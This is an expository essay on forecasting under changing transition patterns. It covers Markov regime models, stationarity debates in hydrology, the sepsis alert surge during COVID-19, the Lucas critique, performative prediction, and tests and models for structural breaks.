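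The right standard for judging the penalty's correlation with |q − π| depends on how much each factor varies. If |q − π| and |R₁ − R₀| are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed with equal spread, the rank correlation between |q − π| and the product is about 0.69, close to the reported 0.729. A fairer test would repeatedly shuffle the values of |R₁ − R₀| among the windows, recalculate the correlation each time, and check whether 0.729 is unusually high. As Goldsmith and colleagues argue about stroke recovery, a shared component doesn't prove that a relationship is false. Mix errors probably contribute to real losses, but this correlation is weak evidence that they do.

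Poudel measured the error rates on calm and crisis days, R₀ and R₁, in the test period, then weighted them once by the training mix and once by the future mix. The gap between the two results therefore leaves out any change in the error rates between training and testing, so it also isn't the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance in use. In a separate check, the gap and the identity's prediction had a correlation of 1.000, which only confirms the algebra.

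A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the penalty either. Suppose a model's error rate is 0.48 on calm days and 0.50 on crisis days, which is plausible because the direction of the market is hard to predict. A mix error of 0.20 then produces a gap of 0.004, while the penalty is 0.186. The formula is meant as an upper limit, so the two figures are consistent, but a limit so far above the actual gap is uninformative. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) argues more broadly that theory that bounds performance by the distance between two distributions rarely guarantees high accuracy on the new one.

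### Why 0.084 says little about forecasting

The training-only penalty uses a one-day probability to forecast the mix over a two-year test period, which has about 500 trading days. In the worked example, the chain predicts a crisis share of 16.4% or 17.9%, depending on where it starts, but Poudel's method would use 2%. Since 2% is small compared with the training share, the penalty mostly ranks windows by how much crisis their training data contained.

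Replacing the 2% with the chain's proper two-year forecast would not help much. That forecast is close to the long-run mix in every window, so the predicted gap is always near zero, but the realised shares still vary by chance. *Markovian Memory Embedded in Two-State Natural Processes* (2008) shows that persistence changes how widely the observed share varies around its long-run value. In the example, the crisis share over 500 days has a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if the days were independent. Someone who knew both transition probabilities exactly still could not predict which two-year periods would have more crisis days than usual.

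Poudel attributes the low correlation to the difficulty of estimating p₀₁ when transitions are rare. That difficulty is real, but the example suggests it isn't the main one here. About 33 crises would occur in 2,000 days, enough to place p₀₁ between roughly 1.3% and 2.7%. Rarer crises would widen this range, but even a precise one-day probability would not give a two-year forecast. The low correlation also doesn't show that the transition rule changed, because a constant rule could easily produce it. Forecasting the next day or week would test the chain better, because the starting state makes a large difference over those periods.

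### How the regimes were labelled

Poudel used a two-state hidden Markov model to infer the regimes from daily returns and volatility over twenty days, and called the more volatile state a crisis. Volatility is also an input to the models and to the classifier that told calm from crisis. The classifier had one of the variables that defined the regimes, so it is not surprising that it could separate them almost perfectly.

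Poudel labeled each day by reconstructing the whole sequence of regimes, so a label can depend on later days, which an operator has not yet seen. *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024), which uses a different method to infer regimes, reports that they usually switch about twice as often when inferred in real time as in hindsight. Doubling both transition probabilities in the example leaves the long-run share of crisis days at 1/6, but the next-day error rate rises from 0.106 to 0.112 after a calm day and falls from 0.37 to 0.34 after a crisis day.

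The 84 windows are not independent either. Successive eight-year training periods share six years, and the ten markets often fall together. Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024), in *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, note that correlations between countries' markets tend to rise in bear markets. Poudel's interval accounts for five models sharing each window, but not for these links between windows, so it is probably too narrow.

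Shu and colleagues also examined the shorter horizon that Poudel's study leaves out. They tested a strategy that holds a share index when the latest inferred regime is favourable and otherwise moves everything into a risk-free asset. In tests on American, German and Japanese indices from 1990 to 2023, with trading costs and a one-day delay included, their preferred version raised annual returns by roughly 1% to 4% compared with holding the index throughout, and it reduced the largest losses. The strategy never predicts when a regime will change, so its gains come from forecasting that the current one will persist.

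## Why might past transitions not recur?

The share-trading strategy that Shu and colleagues tested makes money only while market regimes last about as long as they used to. Every transition matrix relies on the past in a similar way. Suppose the delivery robot's operator has counted 1,000 clear days, 100 of which led to a bad day, and today is clear. The operator concludes that tomorrow has a 10% chance of bad weather, and that the stored model for bad weather will work if it comes. That conclusion needs five premises:

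1. The list of environments is complete.
2. The present environment holds all the relevant history.
3. The transition probabilities are constant.
4. An environment that returns has the same distribution as before.
5. The system does not affect what comes next.

A longer record makes the 10% more precise, but it would look just as precise if one of these premises were about to fail.

### An environment missing from the list

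Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, as COVID-19 arrived. No earlier patient record contained the disease, so a transition matrix fitted to those records would have had no column for it.

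| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university paused them between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

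Some of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left a sicker mix of familiar patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14% (953/6,634). The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 extra alerts a day, which must have come from new patients or patients who were sicker than before.

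Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures don't show that it made more mistakes. An alert for someone with severe COVID-19 may well have been justified. But they point out that many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have led to the wrong response.

A forecaster can allow for an unlisted environment without knowing what it will be. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind. It is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If an operator has recorded 50 changes of environment, and two of them led to environments that appeared only once, the chance that the next change leads somewhere new is about 2/50, or 4%. The estimate assumes that new environments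 will keep appearing at the old rate. For a hospital that has seen every kind of season in its records several times, the estimate is zero, and it would also have been zero in January 2020, just before the COVID-19 pandemic.

A system can also withhold a prediction. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases as indeterminate. Withholding predictions limits the damage once unfamiliar patients arrive, but it doesn't help a hospital order equipment for them in advance.

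### History that the present environment leaves out

In a Markov chain, the probability of a shift does not depend on how long the present environment has lasted. This is wrong for seasons, because a winter that began 85 days ago is much more likely to end this week than one that began ten days ago.

The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose half of all frosts are cold snaps, which end on any given day with probability 0.5, and half come from settled high pressure and end with probability 0.1. The operator records both simply as frost. The average frost lasts six days, so a Markov chain fitted to the record gives each one a 17% chance of ending the next day. The true chance is 30% after one day of frost, 16% after four days and 10% after eleven, because a frost that has lasted a long time is probably the settled kind. The chain therefore underestimates the chance of a thaw at the start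 of a frost and overestimates it later.

Hydrologists face a stronger version called long-range dependence. High and low values cluster on every timescale, so wet years come in wet decades and wet decades in wet centuries. *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) illustrates the effect with an artificial series of 1,000 values. A single stationary process generated the whole series, yet the first 150 values contain a large rise at step 70 and a smaller drop at step 120. Common statistical practice would be to fit a different model to each of the three periods separated by these shifts.

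Long-range dependence makes a long record much less informative. If years are independent, the standard deviation of an average over n years is proportional to 1/√n, so a 100-year average varies a tenth as much as a single year. With long-range dependence, the standard deviation is proportional to n^(H−1), where H is between 0.5 and 1. If H is 0.8, a 100-year average still varies 40% as much as a single year, which makes it about as reliable as an average of six independent years. A Markov chain with few states can't reproduce this, because the influence of its starting state shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step.

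A semi-Markov model restores some of the missing history by letting the chance of leaving an environment depend on the time already spent there. It uses a transition matrix only to choose the next environment. With six environments and ten categories of elapsed time, it needs 84 probabilities (60 for leaving and 24 for the destinations), compared with 30 for the plain chain. The model works well for seasons and frosts but only approximates long-range dependence, where no fixed amount of memory is enough. *Stationarity* (Lins and Cohn, 2011) includes long-term persistence among the problems that hydrologists can't easily solve.

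### A rule that changes

Engineers decide how high to build flood walls by looking at past floods. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that climate change had undermined this practice. The practice assumes stationarity, which they described as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". The world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, they noted, and much of that infrastructure has to last for decades.

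The argument about water is that the transition rule itself is changing. Warmer air holds more moisture and less winter precipitation stays on the ground as snow, so the chance that a flood year follows an ordinary one may change.

A small change in the rule can matter a lot over the life of a structure. If a flood has a 1% chance of topping a wall each year, the chance of at least one such flood in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If the yearly chance rises steadily from 1% to 3% over that time, the 50-year chance is 64%.

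The 2008 article drew several replies. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, questioned whether stationarity was dead or merely had secondary status. Lins and Cohn argued that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one whose relation to reality is uncertain.

In *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) made the more technical objection that a process is, by definition, nonstationary only if its statistics, such as its mean, are a deterministic function of time. If the mean varies at random, a forecaster can treat that variation as part of the process. For example, if a river's flow has a standard deviation of 3 units around a mean that itself varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 4, the flow is a stationary process with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²)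 = 5. They concluded that a forecaster who expects a change but doesn't know what it will be should use a stationary model with more uncertainty.

They also see the choice of model as a trade-off between bias and variance. Adding a trend means estimating more parameters, which makes forecasts vary more, so it is worthwhile only if it removes a larger bias. A trend based on unreliable projections can increase both. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari accept a nonstationary model only if the forecaster derives the function of time by reasoning instead of reading it off the data, and then checks it against data not used to build the model.

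Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of “Stationarity is Dead”*, agreed that any useful model contains a stationary random component, and that a trend may be impossible to identify from observations alone. But they argued that thermodynamics gives a reason to expect a trend. If a real trend is still small compared with natural variation, a statistical test will probably miss it, so the lack of a visible trend is little reassurance about the coming decades. Engineers can learn how a new dam or a growing city affects a river by studying other rivers with similar changes, but they have no second globe to study for the effects of climate change.

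Milly and colleagues also argued that their critics had effectively conceded nonstationarity, because if the future calls for more uncertainty than the past, the variance has changed. This argument works against Lins and Cohn, who wrote that human influence on the climate might *increase* uncertainty. It works less well against Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, who can answer that the process was always this variable and the record was too short to show it.

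Projecting a change helps a forecaster only if the projection is more accurate than assuming no change. Suppose the chance of a bad day after a clear one will rise from 10% to 14%. Keeping the old figure gives an error of four percentage points. An unbiased projection with a standard error of three points would do better on average, and one with a standard error of six would do worse. Physical reasoning can make the projection more precise than three winters of counts can, which supports Milly and colleagues where the physics is strong. They concede that nobody has yet found a suitable replacement for methods that assume stationarity.

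### A familiar environment with a new average

A forecaster can predict the next environment correctly and still have the wrong model for it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on intensive-care patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did in its original period.

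The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied a common form of this problem, the location shift, in which the average of a series moves to a new level. In a review with Jennifer Castle, summarized by the research institute INET Oxford, they use UK economic growth and unemployment during a recession as examples. They argue that a badly specified model rarely causes forecasts to fail by itself, but structural breaks do, especially location shifts.

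Location shifts do so much damage because many forecasting models pull their forecasts back towards a long-run average. Imagine that in past winters the robot used an average of 5% of its battery per kilometre, and that after an unusual day its use moved halfway back to 5% by the next day. This winter the weather is the same but the town has laid rougher paving, which raises the average to 8%. Ignoring random variation, the next four days look like this:

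| Day | Actual use | Forecast from past winters | Error | Persistence forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50% | 5.00% | 1.50 | 5.00% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 7.25% | 5.75% | 1.50 | 6.50% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7.63% | 6.13% | 1.50 | 7.25% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 7.81% | 6.31% | 1.50 | 7.63% | 0.19 |

The forecasts from the model based on past winters are too low by the same amount every day because the model keeps reverting to the old average. The persistence forecast doesn't revert to an average, so it soon catches up. Before the shift, reverting to the average made the model more accurate than the persistence forecast.

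Forecasters can keep such a model and correct its level. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) describes how economic forecasters adjusted the constant in an equation by the average of its recent errors. He credits this practice with making the forecasts issued with the Wharton model of the US economy better than those from its published equations. In the robot's case, the correction can't help on the first day, but adding that day's error of 1.5 points to every later forecast makes them all exact. With real data, correcting by a single day's error would double the variance of the forecast errors when nothing has shifted, so forecasters average several errors and adapt more slowly.

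### A policy that changes behaviour

Suppose a robot packs fresh snow into ice when it crosses at normal speed. An operator who counted how often snow turned to ice when the town had two robots will underestimate the rate once the town has two hundred.

Lucas made the classic argument of this kind about economic policy. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that output tends to be higher and unemployment lower when inflation is high. In his explanation, producers see the price of their own goods rise but can't tell how much of that is general inflation. They produce more only to the extent that prices have risen further than they expected.

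Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5% above its trend, and that inflation averages 2%, as everyone expects. The record will show output 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below it in years with none. An economist who fits a line to these data gets

output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

and tells the government that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. The government tries it. Once producers expect 6%, none of the inflation is unexpected and output returns to its trend. The equation fitted every year in the record, and it failed because the government acted on it.

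The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, it depends on the share of price variation that is specific to individual goods. If that share is half, producers treat half of any unexpected price rise as a real rise in the price of their own goods. If a new policy makes general inflation three times as variable, the share falls to a quarter and the slope halves.

In Lucas's summary of the argument, economic models describe the best decisions of people and firms, those decisions depend on what people expect, and so any change in policy changes the model. In another of his examples, a tax credit for investment switches on and off according to a two-state Markov chain. Firms have little reason to hurry if they expect the credit to be permanent, but they will bring purchases forward if they expect it to end soon. Lucas calculated that if the credit stayed off for five years and on for one, on average,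 switching it on would have about 4.5 times the effect that economists had estimated by treating it as permanent. He expected a better treatment of delays to lower this figure somewhat. Because the firms' response depends on the transition matrix, data from one matrix can't be applied to another without adjustment.

He accepted that models could still forecast well in the short term, because people usually adapt slowly. But sometimes people adapt at once, as when they change their spending habits in response to a tax rise that the government says is temporary.

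His own remedy was to model how behaviour depends on the policy rule. He thought this could work if governments announced clear rules and kept to them, because forecasters and the public would then expect the same thing. The remedy relies on rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, argues that this assumption fails when averages shift unexpectedly. That is a serious objection to the remedy, but it leaves most of the critique intact, because people's responses to a new policy can break an old equation even if their expectations are wrong.

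### Predictions that change the outcome

People may also respond to one particular model. A spammer, for example, can rewrite a message until it gets past a filter. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, simulate loan applicants who adapt to a bank's model of default risk. Applicants can change some of their features, such as the number of credit lines they have open, but not others, such as their age. The cost of a change rises with its square, so the best response to a feature with weight θ is to change it from x to

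x′ = x − εθ

where ε is larger when changes are cheaper. If the weight on open credit lines is 2 and ε is 0.5, every applicant closes one. Their chance of default stays the same, so the bank's model now underestimates it. The bank retrains, and the applicants respond to the new model.

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. This can happen without deception. If a bank charges a high interest rate because it expects a borrower to default, the higher payments make default more likely. The distribution then depends on the model and is written D(θ), where θ now stands for all the model's parameters.

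Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that retraining is the usual response to every kind of distribution shift. If the model itself causes the shift, repeated retraining may or may not converge. Suppose a shop displays more bread when it expects to sell more, and the display attracts customers, so that sales are 10 loaves plus half the prediction. The first model predicts 0, the shop sells 10, and the retrained model predicts 10. The shop then sells 15. The table continues this process and compares the factor of one half with two others. With a negative factor, a higher prediction lowers the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam.

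| Retraining round | Outcome = 10 + 0.5 × prediction | Outcome = 10 + 1.2 × prediction | Outcome = 10 − 1.2 × prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 | −2 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 | −4.9 |
| Later | Approaches 20 | Grows without limit | Swings ever more widely |

With a factor of 0.5, a prediction of 20 produces sales of 20, so retraining would change nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. If the prediction starts elsewhere, each round of retraining halves its distance from 20. With a factor of 1.2, the stable point is −50, but each round multiplies the prediction's distance from that point by 1.2, so retraining moves the prediction further away.

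Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the environment, the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. The slope of the loss function changes by at least γ per unit of change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit of change in either the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single predicted number, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The theorem therefore guarantees that retraining converges for a factor of 0.5, but not for 1.2 or −1.2.

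The condition describes the worst case, so some systems that violate it will still settle down. But Perdomo and colleagues construct examples showing that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions fails. In one of their simplest examples, no stable point exists. For instance, drivers might all avoid a road whenever an app puts the probability of a jam at 0.5 or more, and all use it otherwise. Predicting 1 then empties the road and predicting 0 fills it, so a retrained model alternates between the two and is wrong every time. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 instead of 1.

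Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the bread example with a factor of −1.2, training on an equal mixture of the last two rounds gives predictions of 0, 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6 and 5.1, which go on to settle at about 4.5 because the older data dampen the overcorrection. With a factor of 1.2, the same mixture only slows the growth.

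A stable model can have a higher average error than an unstable one. Suppose the probability of default is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted probability exceeds 0.5. A prediction of 75% is stable, because it leads to defaults in 75% of cases. A prediction of 83% leads to defaults in only 77% of cases, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the additional defaults make the outcome easier to predict. A lender that judged its model only by this error would therefore choose the one that harms borrowers more.

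Perdomo and colleagues allow the system to affect its environment, but their theorem also requires D, which describes that effect, to stay the same over time. If the bank uses the same model in two different years, it must get the same distribution both times. This requirement would fail if applicants learned better tricks from one year to the next, or if a spammer got a new tool for writing messages.

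### Does every change look stationary over a long enough span?

The artificial series of Koutsoyiannis and Montanari suggests a general defence of relying on past transitions. An apparent new rule in 150 observations may be normal variation in a process that stays the same over 1,000. A forecaster could similarly treat a pandemic as a rare state that the record was too short to include. They could also treat a change in the transition matrix as a switch between two matrices that alternate under a constant rule.

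Forecasters need some form of stationarity, because they can't learn from data unless something stays constant. But it doesn't have to be the transition matrix. The laws of physics are the same as they were in 1900, but the air now contains more carbon dioxide, so the chance of a flood can change.

The larger process may also be impossible to estimate in the time available. Suppose the chance of a bad day after a clear one is 5% in some periods and 20% in others, and each kind of period lasts 20 years on average. This process is stationary, and the chance averages 12.5% over many centuries. An operator who starts in a 5% period and keeps records for ten years has a 63% chance of seeing no change, and so not learning that the 20% periods exist. Someone who knew the whole process would forecast about 8% for five years ahead, but an operator who had seen no change would forecast 5% and have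 ten years of data to support it.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would use the recent average for short-term forecasts and the average of the whole process, with its larger variance, for long-term ones. Their advice is a good reason to make long-term forecasts less certain, but it doesn't justify relying on a transition matrix estimated from a short record. It also offers little help with changes that have no precedent. Milly and colleagues note that even the geological record contains no rise in greenhouse gases as rapid as the present one, so a longer record would not show what usually follows such a rise.

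## Can a change in the transition pattern be detected or forecast?

An operator who suspects that the transition rule has changed can compare old transitions with recent ones. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, worked out how to test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Their test has the same form as the chi-square test for any table of counts:

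1. Split the record into two spans.
2. Estimate each transition probability from both spans together, as if the rule were constant.
3. Use these estimates to work out how many transitions of each kind to expect in each span.
4. Add up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count: χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

A large total is evidence against a constant rule.

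### A doubling that the test misses

Suppose 4 of 400 calm days led to a crisis, and then 8 of the next 400 did. The estimated chance of a crisis has doubled, from 1% to 2%. At the pooled rate of 12/800, or 1.5%, each span should contain 6 calm days that led to a crisis and 394 that didn't, so

χ² = 2²/6 + 2²/6 + 2²/394 + 2²/394 = 1.35

The total of 1.35 is below the usual threshold of 3.84, which a constant rule would exceed only 5% of the time. A constant rule would produce a total of 1.35 or more about a quarter of the time, so the test gives no reason to reject a constant rule.

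That doesn't show the rule is constant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two probabilities is about 0.6 to 6.6, so the chance of a crisis may have fallen by as much as two-fifths or risen more than sixfold. The table shows how often the test would detect a real doubling from 1% to 2%.

| Calm days on each side of the change | Expected crises before and after | Chance of detecting the doubling |
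|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 and 8 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10 and 20 | 45% |
| 2,300 | 23 and 46 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 40 and 80 | 96% |

An 80% chance of detecting the change therefore requires more than six years of calm days both before and after it. Changes in common transitions are much easier to detect. About 200 clear days on each side are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the chance that a clear day turns bad.

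Testing a whole matrix at once makes a change in one probability harder to detect. With six environments, the test compares 30 independent probabilities, and the threshold rises from 3.84 to 43.8. Detecting a change in just one of them takes about three times as much data. An operator who worries about one transition should test it alone, but has to choose both the transition and the date of the split before looking at the counts. Trying every date in the middle 70% of the record and keeping the largest total raises the threshold for one probability to between 8 and 9.

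The test can also raise false alarms, because it assumes that the next environment depends only on the present one. If crises come in clusters, their number varies more from span to span than the test allows for. If clustering doubles the variance of that number, a test designed to reject a constant rule 5% of the time will reject it about 17% of the time. The shifts in Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's artificial series could mislead an operator in the same way, since a single stationary process produced them.

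Anderson and Goodman also derived a test for how much history matters. For the robot, it would compare clear days that followed a bad day with clear days that followed a clear day. Suppose 8 of 40 days in the first group were followed by bad weather, and 32 of 360 in the second. The chi-square total is 4.9, so the operator should add yesterday's weather to the description of the present before testing whether the rule has changed.

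### Transitions that have never happened

If a transition has never occurred, an operator can still put an upper limit on its probability. If each clear day has a chance p of leading to snow, the chance that n clear days pass without snow is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 400 clear days with no snow, the 95% upper limit is 3/400, or 0.75% a day. At that rate, the chance of snow within 100 clear days is 53%, so that record doesn't rule out a winter in which snow is more likely than not.

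Here n counts only days in the starting environment. If a town has five years of records but only 20 days of frost, the upper limit on the probability of any transition out of frost that is not in the records is about 14%.

The rule of three applies to a transition that the operator has named in advance. "Anything not on the list" also qualifies, as long as the operator drew up the list before the record began. If a hospital has recorded 50 changes of environment and none led to an unlisted environment, the upper limit on the probability that the next change will do so is 6%, whereas Good's estimate can be zero. But the limit does not apply to the combined probability of all the transitions missing from the record, because there may be many rare ones. The rule of three also assumes that p is constant. The 0.75% limit describes the 400 days in the record and applies to next winter only if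 the transition rule is still the same.

### Letting an indicator set the probabilities

A test can only find a change that has already happened. To anticipate one, economists have let the transition probabilities depend on something they can measure beforehand. In Filardo (1998), *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, each entry in a two-regime matrix is a function of an indicator z. The usual choice is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

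p(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c₀ + c₁z)))

If c₁ is zero, the transition probability is constant. According to the *User's Guide* for EViews, a statistics program, Diebold, Lee and Weinbach (1994) and Filardo (1994) both used two-regime models with varying transition probabilities, while Hamilton's model of US output has constant ones.

In an earlier example, colder weather raised the chance that normal pavement would freeze in a given minute from 5% to 20%, and the robot's filter took about four minutes to make up for its outdated matrix. Let z be the temperature drop in degrees, and suppose the drop in that example was four degrees. Then c₀ = −2.94 and c₁ = 0.39, and a robot with a thermometer would have used the right probability from the first minute. The same formula gives 54% for a drop of eight degrees. If the record contains no such drop, the 54% depends entirely on the logistic curve having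 the right shape.

Filardo's 1994 application was to US industrial production, with the growth of a leading indicator in the transition probabilities. Estima reports that the published results contain clear errors and that nobody can reproduce them from the data he provided. It fitted the model again to a reconstructed dataset for 1948 to 1991. Its coefficients imply the following probabilities for the next month:

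| Growth of the leading indicator in the previous month | Expansion turns into recession | Recession continues |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 0.2% | 56% |
| 0% | 1.2% | 80% |
| −1% | 6.5% | 93% |
| −2% | 28% | 98% |
| Not used (constant probabilities) | 2.8% | 76% |

Adding the indicator improves the fit, raising the log-likelihood from −594.8 to −587.2 with two extra coefficients. An irrelevant indicator would produce a rise this large about once in 2,000 records. But this result only measures fit to past data and doesn't test forecasts. The model with constant probabilities implies only about 13 moves into recession in the 514 months, so the estimate of how the risk of recession depends on the indicator is based on few events. There is even less evidence on how recessions end, because months of expansion reveal almost nothing about it. Estima warns against reading too much into that column for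 this reason.

The recession regime also differs between the two models. Its average growth is −1.4% a month with constant transition probabilities and −0.9% with varying ones. Because the regimes are hidden, changing the transition rule changes the estimate of when they occurred.

The indicator faces another restriction when regimes are hidden. Filardo shows that the usual estimation method is justified if the indicator is uncorrelated with the present regime, given the observed data. If a town sends out its gritting lorries only once the pavements are icy, the number of lorries is a bad indicator, because it carries information about the present environment as well as the next one. Using the count only to set transition probabilities would mix up the two. Filardo considers last period's value of an indicator a reasonable choice in many problems, though not when the observed data respond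 to a change of regime with a delay. Operators usually cannot check directly whether an indicator meets the condition, because the regime is unobserved. The alternative is to model the indicator and the data together.

An indicator also has a limited forecasting range. Last month's value gives this month's probabilities, but forecasting next year's requires forecasting the indicator too. Using only its expected value can give the wrong probability. If the leading indicator is equally likely to grow or shrink by 1%, the chance that an expansion ends is 3.4% (the average of 0.2% and 6.5%), rather than the 1.2% the model gives for zero growth.

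### Drawing the next regime from past ones

When no indicator is available, a forecaster can still allow for a break by assuming that it will resemble past breaks. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, a working paper that became a journal article two years later, apply this idea to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. In regime j, the rate in month t is

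yₜ = αⱼ + φⱼyₜ₋₁ + σⱼεₜ

where εₜ is random noise. Each month the process either stays in regime j, with probability pⱼ, or moves on to regime j + 1. It never returns to an old regime, so every break brings new values of α, φ and σ. What links the regimes is that nature draws these values from common distributions:

(αⱼ, φⱼ) ~ Normal(b, B)  and  1/σⱼ² ~ Gamma(v, d)

The probabilities pⱼ also come from a common distribution. The model estimates all these distributions from the past regimes, so it can generate regimes that have not happened yet. Hamilton's recurring regimes are the special case in which only a few sets of values are possible. Assuming that old regimes return makes the estimates more precise if they do, but if they don't, the estimates stay wrong however much data the forecaster collects.

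The forecast weights two possibilities, no break and at least one break, by their probabilities. Suppose the robot's battery use per kilometre averaged 4%, 6% and 5% in three successive periods and averages 9% in the current one, and each week has a 2% chance of a break. The chance of no break in 50 weeks is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If there is a break, the best guess for the new level is the average of all four levels, 6%. The forecast for 50 weeks ahead is 0.36 × 9 + 0.64 × 6 = 7.1%. The forecast for next week is 8.9%, because a break is unlikely by then.

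Pesaran and colleagues estimated their model on monthly data from 1947 to 1997 and found six breaks. They then forecast each of the next 60 months from December 1997. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Forecast based on | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Last regime, allowing for new breaks | 1.37 |
| Last regime only | 1.58 |
| Most recent five years | 2.00 |
| All past data, with more weight on recent months | 2.04 |
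| All past data, equally weighted | 2.06 |

They also checked how often the actual rate fell outside the middle 90% of the forecast distribution, which should happen in about 10% of months. It happened in 35% of months for forecasts based on the last regime alone and in 18% for the model with new breaks. In 2001 and 2002, when interest rates fell sharply, the figures were 67% for the last regime alone and zero for the model with breaks. But the model with breaks did worse from 1998 to 2000, when the reported percentages imply that the rate fell outside its range in 11 of the 36 months, compared with 5 for the last regime alone.

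So the model's advantage comes from the two years after what was probably another break. Its success there is encouraging, but all 60 forecasts start from the same month and cover the same series, so they amount to little more than one test. If rates had stayed near their 1998 level, the simpler forecast might well have been more accurate.

In a broader test, *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compares several models of breaks, including a version of this one, with methods that ignore breaks or use only a recent window of data. The test uses 60 US series from 1959 to 2011, about three-quarters of which have at least one break. It makes new forecasts from each successive date in roughly the last 60% of the record.

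| Forecasts | Series where a break model had the smallest error | Series where a no-break model gave the best probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly data, 1 quarter ahead | 85% | about 80% |
| Quarterly data, 4 quarters ahead | 77% | about 80% |
| Monthly data, 1 month ahead | 67% | 95% |
| Monthly data, 12 months ahead | 67% | 100% |

The first column exaggerates the advantage of break models. Most differences in error were below 5%, and on average they were not statistically significant. Each figure also compares the best of eight break models with the best of seven or nine others, both chosen after the results were known. If all 15 quarterly models were equally good, a break model would still come first about 53% of the time. An operator has to choose a model in advance, and none was consistently best. The model of Pesaran and colleagues was best for 8 of the 39 quarterly series one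 quarter ahead and for 3 of them a year ahead.

The second column shows scores for the whole forecast distribution, based on the probability it gave to what happened. Bauwens and colleagues attribute the reversal at least partly to differences in the width of the forecasts. For example, two bell-shaped forecasts might have the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. The wider forecast gives a third less probability to an outcome at the centre, but about eight times as much to an outcome 3 units away. Allowing for breaks therefore lowers the score slightly in quiet periods and raises it substantially when a break comes. The average differences in this score were not significant either, and they do not support the idea that modelling breaks generally improves probability forecasts.

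### When a higher-level assumption is better

Both approaches let the transition probabilities or the regimes change, but they do so by assuming that something else stays constant.

| Method | What has to stay constant | Evidence for estimating it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transition matrix | The transition probabilities | All transitions out of each environment |
| Probabilities that depend on an indicator | The coefficients c₀ and c₁ | About 13 moves into recession in 43 years |
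| Regimes drawn from a common distribution | The distributions of new regimes and of the chance of a break | Seven regimes in 50 years |

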